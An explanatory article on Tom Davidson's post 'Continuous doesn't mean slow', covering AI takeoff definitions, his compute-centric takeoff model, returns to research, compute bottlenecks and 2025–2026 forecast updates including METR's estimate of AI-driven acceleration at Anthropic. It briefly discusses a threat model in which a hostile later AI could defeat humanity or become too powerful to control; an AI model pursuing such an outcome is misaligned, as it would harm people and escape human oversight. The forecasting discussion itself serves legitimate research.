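# Tom Davidson's "Continuous doesn't mean slow": how AI progress could be gradual and still very fast

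## What does the post argue, and why was gradual progress thought reassuring?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly matching human abilities to fully matching them and then far exceeding them. Forecasters have long disagreed about whether AI will improve smoothly or in leaps during takeoff, and about how many months or years takeoff will last. In spring 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a short post, "Continuous doesn't mean slow", about how the two questions are related.

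The post appeared on Planned Obsolescence, which Kelsey Piper and Ajeya Cotra describe in *New blog Planned Obsolescence* as a blog about AI futurism and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. The audio version came out on 12 April 2023, and the post went up on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, on 10 May. Cotra and Piper summarise the argument in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*. They write that a lab whose AI can do everything its staff do will be able to expand its workforce by a factor of 100,000, and that if those AIs work on AI research, they could produce systems far beyond human ability in less than a year.

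### Smoothness and speed

Progress is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, so that slightly weaker systems come before each stronger one. A discontinuity is a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, and Davidson calls it substantial if it equals more than ten years. Speed is how much progress happens in a given amount of calendar time.

If two quantities grow exponentially, one doubling every year and the other every month, both follow smooth curves without jumps. After twelve months, though, the first has grown 2-fold and the second 2¹² = 4,096-fold.

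Progress can also be discontinuous and slow. Suppose a measure of performance rises by 2 percent a year, jumps by 25 percent in a single day, and then returns to 2 percent a year. The jump equals about eleven years of earlier progress, so it is a substantial discontinuity by Davidson's standard. Yet ten years later the measure is only about 50 percent higher than it was before the jump.

At extreme speeds, the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress can look empty. If a program went from ordinary to all-powerful in a millisecond, continuous improvement would mean only that intermediate versions existed briefly, and nobody would have had a chance to look at them. The practical value of smooth progress therefore depends on its speed, which determines how long each intermediate stage lasts.

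A capabilities takeoff is the growth in what AI can do, while an impact takeoff is the growth in its effects on the world, for example on economic output. Impact can lag behind capabilities because firms take time to put a new system to use. Davidson's post is about capabilities, whereas the best-known definition of a "slow" takeoff is about impact.

### Why continuity was a comfort

Older arguments about AI risk often pictured a single "seed AI" that would improve itself explosively until it became a superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses some observers' claim that the case for worry has since shifted towards more moderate scenarios. The seed-AI scenario combines a sudden jump in capabilities with fast progress. It was easy to assume that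 gradual progress would therefore be slow, and that anyone who doubted the jump was predicting a long, manageable transition.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the gradual view its standard definition in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano expects the economy to spend some time growing at close to 19 percent a year before it reaches 100 percent.

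A takeoff can count as slow under Christiano's definition and still happen quickly. For example, an economy could double in four years, then in two, then in one. That would meet his condition, and all three doublings would take only seven years. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, every later doubling would fit into the following twelve months, though physical limits would break the pattern at some point.

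Alexander reports two reasons for Christiano's expectation. First, someone who can build a remarkable thing today could probably have built a slightly less remarkable version a little earlier, and that version would have been worth having too, so few transformative inventions arrive without meaningful precursors. Second, historical trends tend to look smooth when plotted. On a chart of British GDP, the Industrial Revolution is part of a steady exponential curve. Christiano concluded that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already made strange, and where people were probably already alarmed.

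*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which Alexander published a month before Davidson's post, explains most clearly why gradual progress could be a reason for hope. He expects many generations of AI between present systems and one that could defeat humanity unaided. These intermediate AIs would be at least somewhat cooperative, and some would be as clever as Einstein or well beyond. They might solve the alignment problem outright. Engineers might learn from their failures, finding fixes that more or less carry over from each generation to the next, or the failures might frighten people into slowing AI down. The AIs might also prepare defences, such as vaccines against a pathogen that a later, hostile system would otherwise use. The outcome then depends on whether the dangerous AI comes before or after helpful AIs able to stop it, and Alexander expects it to come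 after.

That answer holds only if the helpful AIs are around long enough to do the work. Alexander asks readers to picture AI at the level of human genius in the 2030s and world-threatening AI in the 2040s, which leaves about a decade. When he later asks whether takeoff will be slow or fast, the danger he describes is a jump, in which an AI goes from an IQ of 90 to 1000 and spends little or no time at 200. He reassures readers that recent progress has been gradual, but he does not separately consider a smooth climb that takes eight months.

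### The argument

Davidson accepts that AI progress could be continuous but rejects the inference from "gradual" to "slow". His long report on takeoff, released in January 2023, models smooth progress. Alexander's review that June, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, presents it as a fleshed-out version of the gradual view. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the opposing view and expect a sudden break. Davidson's report and interviews explain the reasoning behind the post's two-sentence summary.

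The acceleration starts well before human-level AI, with AI R&D, the research and development that improves AI through better software or chips. In an interview on 80,000 Hours, *Tom Davidson how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson describes an AI that makes the people doing this work perhaps five times as productive. In his scenario, AI then improves faster and can soon do everything that DeepMind and OpenAI employees do, at least those who can work remotely. *AIs accelerating AI research*, a companion post on Planned Obsolescence, also argues that lesser models may have sped up research enormously before any superintelligence exists.

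A toy calculation shows how this can stay smooth and still become very steep. If AI does some share of research work instantly, only the human share takes time. With AI doing 1 percent of the work, research runs about 1 percent faster. At 50 percent it runs twice as fast, at 80 percent five times, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent a hundred times. Each extra percentage point of automation adds more speed than the one before, and going from 98 to 99 percent adds about as much as going from zero to 98. Researchers also have to wait for computers and experiments, which the calculation ignores, so the true gains would be smaller.

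This process ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can readily perform any cognitive task as well as a human professional. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a lab with enough computation to train AGI could run a great many copies. This is where the 100,000-fold workforce comes from. Davidson's best guess, which Alexander quotes, is that going from AGI to superintelligence would take 1 to 12 months. His main reason is that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year, and AGI would raise the effort going into that software more than tenfold.

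The hopeful case also depends most on the length of this final stretch, from human level to far beyond it, because that is when AIs as good as human experts are available to help and none is yet too powerful to control. A short stretch leaves less warning time between clear signs that very powerful AI is near and its arrival. It would also weaken some of Alexander's hopes more than others. Learning from one generation's failures before building the next takes calendar time, and so does agreeing to slow down. AIs working on alignment or vaccines would be less constrained, because the same supply of copies that shortens the takeoff would also multiply their labour.

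### A point of logic and a forecast

The definition of continuity allows for fast progress, since a curve that doubles every month is still continuous. No discovery about AI could change that. Whether takeoff will actually be fast is a separate question, and answering it requires estimates.

One of these is the effective compute gap. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson compares 20%-AI, which could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, with 100%-AI, which could automate all of them. A task counts if AI could automate it profitably with under a year of adaptation. The gap is how many times more effective compute 100%-AI takes. Another is the returns to research, written *r*: the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Other things equal, takeoff is faster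 when the gap is narrower and *r* is higher, but progress could be perfectly smooth whether takeoff is fast or slow.

Cotra and Piper write that a lab "will be able to" multiply its workforce, but that the AIs "could" reach vastly superhuman systems within a year, and only if they work on AI research. That possibility is enough to show that gradual progress doesn't guarantee time, but not that a fast takeoff is probable. For that, Davidson relies on his model, which has a central estimate of about three years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI.

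A sceptic can accept Davidson's logic but reject his forecast, for example because they think chip factories and long training runs will hold AI researchers back, however many there are. MIRI's researchers disagree with Davidson at an earlier step, about whether progress will be continuous. As Alexander explains their view, someone might find a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning. The most debated precedent is the evolution from apes to humans, when a small biological change seems to have brought many new abilities at once. Someone persuaded by this can expect very little time without relying on Davidson's argument.

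### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

Others had pointed out before Davidson that continuous progress need not be slow. Matthew Barnett addressed this on LessWrong in 2019, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, though he still held that dealing with problems as they come up is much more viable if takeoff is continuous. The following year, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* set out to distinguish discontinuous takeoff from fast but continuous takeoff, two possibilities "which are often run together".

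Much of the confusion comes from the word "slow". According to Alexander, who had used the term "slow takeoff" himself, Davidson considers it a misnomer. Alexander compares a continuous but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because no point is much higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but which you still would not want to ski down. *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) also separates speed from continuity, and describes Davidson's model as quite fast and not very discontinuous.

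The old usage has survived in teaching material. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines a slow takeoff as one in which capabilities "improve gradually over months or years", which combines a claim about smoothness with one about duration. According to the same passage, Christiano likens slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, that means roughly one to ten years. In 2024 Raemon, a LessWrong writer, complained that people naturally take "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes a long time, which is not what those who introduced the term meant.

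Christiano argued in 2018 that a slower takeoff means *faster* progress, because AI would have a larger impact on the world sooner. Alexander illustrates this with a chart on which a gradual curve stays above a sudden one until the sudden one jumps up to meet it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected in 2021 that this framing was disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present. Those effects come "earlier" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides don't agree on that date. Yudkowsky is right that the picture depends on where the curves are drawn. The gradual curve is ahead throughout if the two meet in the same year, but it may be behind for most of the period if it is shifted twenty years later.

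Davidson's report avoids these terms by estimating the length of takeoff in years. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, a later work, splits the question into five: how long the transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes, how large the initial speed-up is, whether progress keeps accelerating, how fast it could eventually become, and how far it can go before it meets physical limits. Under this division, a transition lasting several years could still lead to progress many times faster than anything before it.

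## How long does Davidson's model say the climb to human-level AI takes?

Davidson's central estimate of three years comes from the Full Takeoff Model, an economic simulation. The research group Epoch coded it and put it online, where visitors can enter their own assumptions. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) explains the calculation as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the effective compute gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and the speed is how quickly developers increase the effective compute in their largest training run.

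### How the model works

Davidson started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI (AGI). Her forecast combined three quantities. The first was the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The second was algorithmic progress, which lowers this requirement every year. The third was the size of the largest training runs, which grows as chips improve and developers spend more. AGI becomes possible once the largest runs meet the requirement. Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would both improve at steady exponential rates.

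Davidson describes two main changes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanied the draft report. First, he made the rate of progress depend on research effort. Economists model this with "semi-endogenous" growth models, in which extra research speeds up progress but each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress slows if the research budget stays flat.

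Davidson expected budgets to rise steeply once AI proved valuable. The world economy produced about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that paid for human labour. AI that could do a fifth of that work would therefore be worth about $10 trillion a year. By comparison, the world was spending about $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research.

The second change let AI help with AI research before it reaches human level. Davidson guessed that by the time 20%-AI exists, AI will be doing 20 to 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D, speeding up the work by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe the resulting feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises economic output and attracts investment in still better AI. It also speeds up chip research, which makes computation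 cheaper and training runs larger. Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow these loops.

With both changes, Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, although he used the same range of training requirements. He accounted for AI's own contribution to research, larger training budgets, and the huge number of chips that would be available to run AI systems by then.

The model takes continuous progress as an assumption, so its results are no evidence that progress will be smooth.

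### Dividing the gap by the speed

Effective compute in the largest training run is the quality of the algorithms times the FLOP per dollar times the dollars spent. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the length of takeoff in years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of that factor. Davidson's best guess for the gap was 10,000-fold, but he found anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold plausible. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than 5-fold a year during takeoff, and that 100-fold was possible.

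| Effective compute gap | Years at 3.2-fold growth | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 8 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 100 million-fold | 16 | 11.4 | 4 |

Trends at the time could account for only part of this growth. Estimates for image recognition put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 10 to 16 months, and the FLOP a dollar buys was doubling every two and a half years. Together these trends multiply effective compute by 2.2 to 3 each year, so 5-fold annual growth also requires training budgets to roughly double every year. For 100-fold annual growth, higher spending and AI's own research would have to contribute a further factor of 33 to 45.

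Davidson needed a simulation because growth would change during takeoff. He began with a rough calculation in which only people do research. Effective compute grows about 5-fold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's chips they use for a single training run. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years. More realistic bottlenecks stretch this to 12 years, and letting AI do part of the research cuts it to five.

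Davidson then ran the simulation many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. A large gap is impossible if AGI is easy to train, so he excluded those combinations, which lowered the median gap to about 2,000-fold and shortened takeoff to four years. Allowing for the chance that AI R&D is easier to automate than other work shortened takeoff to three years. The largest single reduction, from 12 years to five, came from AI speeding up its own development.

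### Is the gap small or large?

The main argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has about three times as many synapses, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had shaped them for it. Tripling the size of an AI model might therefore be enough to turn 20%-AI into 100%-AI. The "Chinchilla" rule for efficient training increases data in proportion to model size, so a model three times as large takes about ten times the computation. The model might gain even more than humans did, because its training data would triple, while humans spend at most twice as long learning as chimpanzees.

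Davidson draws a similar conclusion from differences between people. A 10 percent larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, which extrapolates to about 60 extra points for a brain three times the size.

A different argument is that the tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms usually need decades to rearrange them so that machines can take over a part. If AI goes from 20% to 100% in a few years, firms won't have time to do this. To take over part of a job without much rearrangement, an AI may have to be almost capable enough to do the whole job.

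The gap could be large because AI's strengths are uneven. AI does best where training data is plentiful, memory matters, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. It might therefore automate a fifth of the economy while remaining far from automating the rest. Davidson suggests that simpler technology may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without bringing anyone close to automating the remainder. Language models already showed some unevenness in 2023. On existing trends, they looked set to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation than others.

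Davidson points out that the comparisons of brains and IQ scores treat intelligence as a single scale and so leave out this unevenness. That makes them weak evidence against a large gap. The argument about rearranging jobs doesn't have this flaw, but it implies a narrower gap only if takeoff is already fast for other reasons.

### The 2023 forecasts

Davidson used his judgement to adjust the model's results, mainly to allow for sudden jumps and for delays in training and deploying AI. He warned that the probabilities, which are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, were "still very much in flux". The last column shows what he would have forecast if his median estimate of the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms had been 10³¹ FLOP. His actual median was 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 100,000 times higher.

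| Time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI | Davidson's forecast | With a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

Davidson still gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff in under a year, and 60% in under five years, when he left aside jumps that the model can't represent. So more than half of his probability of a takeoff in under a year remains if progress is smooth.

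These figures are for tasks across the whole economy. For going from 20% to 100% automation of AI R&D, Davidson gave only about a 10% chance that it would take less than a year and a 30% chance that it would take less than three. He expected AI to automate AI R&D early, so part of that climb would already be over by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work.

A lower training requirement shortens takeoff in two ways. First, it limits the gap, because 20%-AI must lie between existing systems and AGI. If AGI took 1,000 times the effective compute of the largest run so far, the gap would be less than 1,000-fold. Second, it lets developers scale up faster. When the largest run uses only a small share of the world's chips, a lab with enough money can use many more without waiting for new factories. Most of the model's takeoffs of under a year come from a narrow gap combined with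 such a surge in spending. It also helps that in some cases AI has already automated much of AI R&D.

At the other extreme, Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI would have taken at least 10³⁸ FLOP to train.

### Why a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner

Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP regardless of the gap between 20%-AI and AGI. If the gap is 10-fold, 20%-AI takes 10³⁵ FLOP, but if it is 10,000-fold, 20%-AI takes only 10³². With the wider gap, useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research and attract money before AGI. As the full *Takeoff speeds report* explains, a faster takeoff then means a longer wait for AGI, because earlier systems do less to accelerate development.

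In Davidson's simulations, shortening takeoff by two years in this way delayed 100%-AI by three years, so it must have delayed 20%-AI by five. People in that scenario get more years of ordinary progress before a more abrupt change.

Whether an earlier AGI comes with a faster or slower takeoff depends on why it arrives earlier. If AGI turns out to be easier to build than expected, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. If its difficulty stays the same and only the gap widens, AGI also arrives sooner, but takeoff is slower.

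The second result also depends on everything else staying the same. For example, scarce data could make the last tasks hard to automate and early AI less useful to researchers. A slow takeoff could then come with a late AGI.

### Kannegieter's review and Davidson's reply

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) accepts the feedback loops but offers five reasons to expect later dates. One is that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would cause a delay of about 20 months. The other four concern data, abstract reasoning, economic growth and the limits of parallel research.

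Davidson's formula for effective compute has no term for data. Kannegieter argued that AI-written text was polluting the internet data used to train models, and that copyright lawsuits could make more data unavailable. He also doubted that larger versions of 2020-era models would ever reason abstractly enough for safety-critical work. Davidson broadly agreed with the argument about data, but replied that synthetic data might end up better than random internet text. He thought many failures of abstraction would shrink as models grew, but granted that new algorithms, such as ones for memory, might still be necessary and could cause significant delay.

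Davidson's model assumes that automation raises world output almost at once, which he called "aggressive and unrealistic". He doubted that this assumption changed the results much, because AI investment depends more on the share of output that people are willing to invest than on total output. But slow adoption of AI would matter a great deal if investors waited to see profits before spending.

Ten researchers working at once achieve less than ten times as much as one, because they duplicate effort and wait for each other. Davidson's model represents this by raising research effort to a power, 0.7 by default, so that doubling the effort yields 1.6 times as much. Kannegieter thought 0.7 was far too high. Under Davidson's best-guess settings, lowering the power to 0.1, so that a doubling adds only 7 percent, delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried other settings found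 a delay of two or three years.

Davidson answered that the average quality of researchers falls as a human field expands, whereas extra copies of an AI are all equally good. If parallel work were very inefficient, a lab could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Research gains this advantage just as AI takes it over, so a heavier penalty on parallel work could delay AGI and still make progress faster in the final stage.

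Kannegieter's objections are more about when AGI arrives than how long takeoff lasts. A data shortage that delayed 20%-AI and 100%-AI equally would leave the interval between them unchanged. Slow adoption challenges the three-year estimate more directly, because the simulated acceleration depends on money and AI labour arriving during takeoff.

### How the model compares with 2025 and 2026

Training compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that his best-guess settings originally gave AGI in 2040. With updated figures, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

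Davidson also expected spending on AI to grow as its value became visible, and it has. In 2023 he cited estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the whole AI market. By December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year.

Newer models keep Davidson's feedback loops but change other parts. Epoch's successor, GATE, gives AGI in 2034 with its median settings. In a review, Ryan Greenblatt credits it with a better account of how AI earnings pay for new chip factories. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, instead uses a simpler model with only eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035, doubling every five to eleven months, compared with about a year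 in Davidson's report.

The AI Futures Project no longer estimates training requirements from the brain. It first extrapolated METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete. It also separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and counts the computation that experiments use. An earlier version left out diminishing returns to software research, which Davidson's model included from the start. Correcting this and other assumptions moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later.

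The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a way to estimate that date from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2-fold in August and guessed it would be 20-fold with an Automated Coder. The excess over normal speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until spring 2028.

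The same update is relevant to Kannegieter's objections. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, which weakens the argument from abstract reasoning. Eli Lifland still lengthens the forecast to allow for data shortages. The group also began to count the time needed to retrain a model whenever researchers find a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

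In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This implies that AI makes the company's progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, close to the higher of Davidson's two guesses for when 20%-AI arrives. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, previously the group's most bullish member, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

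Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people have also reconsidered their forecasts, although many sceptics remain. Paul Christiano, who gave "slow takeoff" its standard definition, now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

Whether an earlier date for AGI implies a shorter takeoff depends on why AGI is arriving early. If it is easier to train than Davidson assumed, his model implies a narrower gap and a faster climb. If useful AI came long before AGI and sped up the research, the gap may be as wide as he thought, and part of the climb has already happened.

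## Could a lab multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and reach superhuman AI within a year?

Davidson's forecasts cover the climb to 100%-AI, while the post's boldest claim, about a 100,000-fold workforce, concerns what happens afterward. The size of the workforce is mostly arithmetic, but the speed of progress depends on how much research that many workers could do with the chips the lab already has.

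### Where the 100,000 comes from

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Writing one token takes about two FLOP for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token in the training data, which contains many trillions of tokens. If chips ran models as efficiently as they train them, the chips that trained a model in three months could spend the next three months writing about three times as many tokens as the training data contains.

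An illustrative calculation shows how this leads to a factor of 100,000. Suppose a lab trains AGI with 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, which requires chips that perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP per second. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to work at human speed, the same chips can run about 12 million copies. The copies work 168 hours a week, while people work about 40, so they do as many hours of work as about 49 million people. That is about 100,000 times the workforce of a lab with 500 staff.

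The multiplier changes a lot under other assumptions. A lab of 5,000 people would multiply its workforce by 10,000, or by only 1,000 if each copy also needed ten times as much computation. The lab would also need some of the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

AI labour can also grow this much without a jump. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI labour grows about 25-fold a year. Effective training compute grows 10-fold, which makes each copy more capable, and the compute available for running copies grows 2.5-fold. At that rate, AI labour would grow 100,000-fold in just over three and a half years.

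### Why progress would grow by much less

A lab with 100,000 times the workers would progress less than 100,000 times as fast, partly because adding parallel workers brings diminishing returns. By default, Davidson raises the number of workers to the power of 0.7, so 100,000 times the workers would provide about 3,200 times the useful labour.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI R&D is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. If labour becomes 3,200 times as productive and compute stays the same, research speeds up about 84-fold. That would still fit a year's research into just over four days, but the formula may not hold for an increase so far beyond anything a lab has experienced.

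Finally, each new improvement would be harder to make than the last, even for a lab working 84 times as fast. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, *r*.

### When does progress accelerate?

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. So a lab must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*) to double quality once, which means each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last.

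If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many workers do it, so it takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose full automation makes software progress ten times as fast at first, so that efficiency doubles in 1.2 months instead of a year. The table shows what would then happen on fixed hardware if *r* stayed constant.

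| *r* | Ten doublings, counted in first-doubling times | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 100,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 10 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 25 | 30 months | nearly 9 years |

A modest difference in *r* thus determines whether takeoff lasts months or years. At *r* = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 11 months, so physical limits must slow progress at some point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that software might improve 100,000-fold before that happens. The number of doublings between AGI and superintelligence is also unknown.

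### What the evidence says about *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past progress with the effort behind it. For example, if software efficiency doubled six times while cumulative research effort doubled five times, *r* would be 1.2.

Daniel Eth and Davidson applied this reasoning in March 2025 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They consider AI that can carry out the whole development cycle by itself, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new systems. They conclude from the empirical evidence that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns, which means *r* could be above 1 even without more hardware.

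In a follow-up later that year, Davidson estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. He gave only about a 20 percent chance to compressing more than ten years, which is the scale that the most dramatic reading of the post suggests.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust existing estimates of *r*. The estimates measure how much less computation it takes to train a model, and nobody knows whether research is equally productive by other measures of software quality. They also depend on whose work counts as AI research, which can be defined too narrowly, leaving out neighbouring fields that contributed, or too broadly, including people who didn't.

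The most serious difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover. Some of the apparent gains from better software may have come from larger computers. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs but only a little in small ones. If many discoveries are like this, researchers with fixed hardware would find fewer of them, and the *r* that matters for a software-only acceleration would be lower than the historical *r*.

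### Could scarce compute stop it?

Millions of AI researchers could produce ideas much faster than a lab could test them. Testing an idea often requires training a model, and the most informative tests may need a large part of the lab's chips. With 100,000 times as many workers and the same hardware, each worker would have a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that a staff member has now. Running the 12 million copies in the earlier example would leave no chips for experiments.

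Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, labour and compute are like left and right shoes, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. The higher σ is, the more labour can make up for missing compute. The next table shows the effect of raising labour 100,000-fold while compute stays fixed, using a standard production function that gives the two inputs equal weight.

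| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold |
| 1 | about 320-fold |
| 2 | about 25,000-fold |

If σ is 0.5, AI researchers can at most double the lab's output, however numerous or capable they are. This is a more fundamental objection than diminishing returns because it caps the speed-up.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research, but its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI could keep accelerating its own development. The second model accounts for the growing compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest systems. In that model σ is close to zero, so extra labour achieves little without a proportional increase in compute. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model, and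 the limited data on wages and research compute can't settle which model is right.

Labs could also run short of other things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data and three uses of computation (experiments, training and running AI researchers) as separate potential bottlenecks. If AI could do all but one part of the research, for instance, the people doing that part would hold back the rest.

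Kwa offers some evidence against the most rigid version of this worry about human labour. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding. If code were useless without a matching increase in their other work, they would have had no reason to more than double their code output. This evidence applies only to different kinds of labour, though, and is little help in judging whether labour can replace chips.

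*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways a lab might get around a shortage of compute: better extrapolation from small experiments, experiments that need less compute, methods that rely less on computation, and discoveries that need no experiments. Eth and Davidson also point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continued, a lab could test more and more ideas on the same chips.

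Experiments that need less compute help only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same difficulty. Suppose they can judge an idea only by testing it on a tenth of the lab's chips for a month. Better software would produce a more capable system in each run, but the lab could still complete only ten runs a month. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn about large systems from small experiments, and labs publish little about that.

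### The acceleration METR observed at Anthropic

The estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

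The main measurement is how fast Anthropic's scores have risen on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That figure depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's models have also scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

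Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that unreleased models matter to the result. The public models alone could be explained by a single step up with the model Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said that this information could help other developers go faster.

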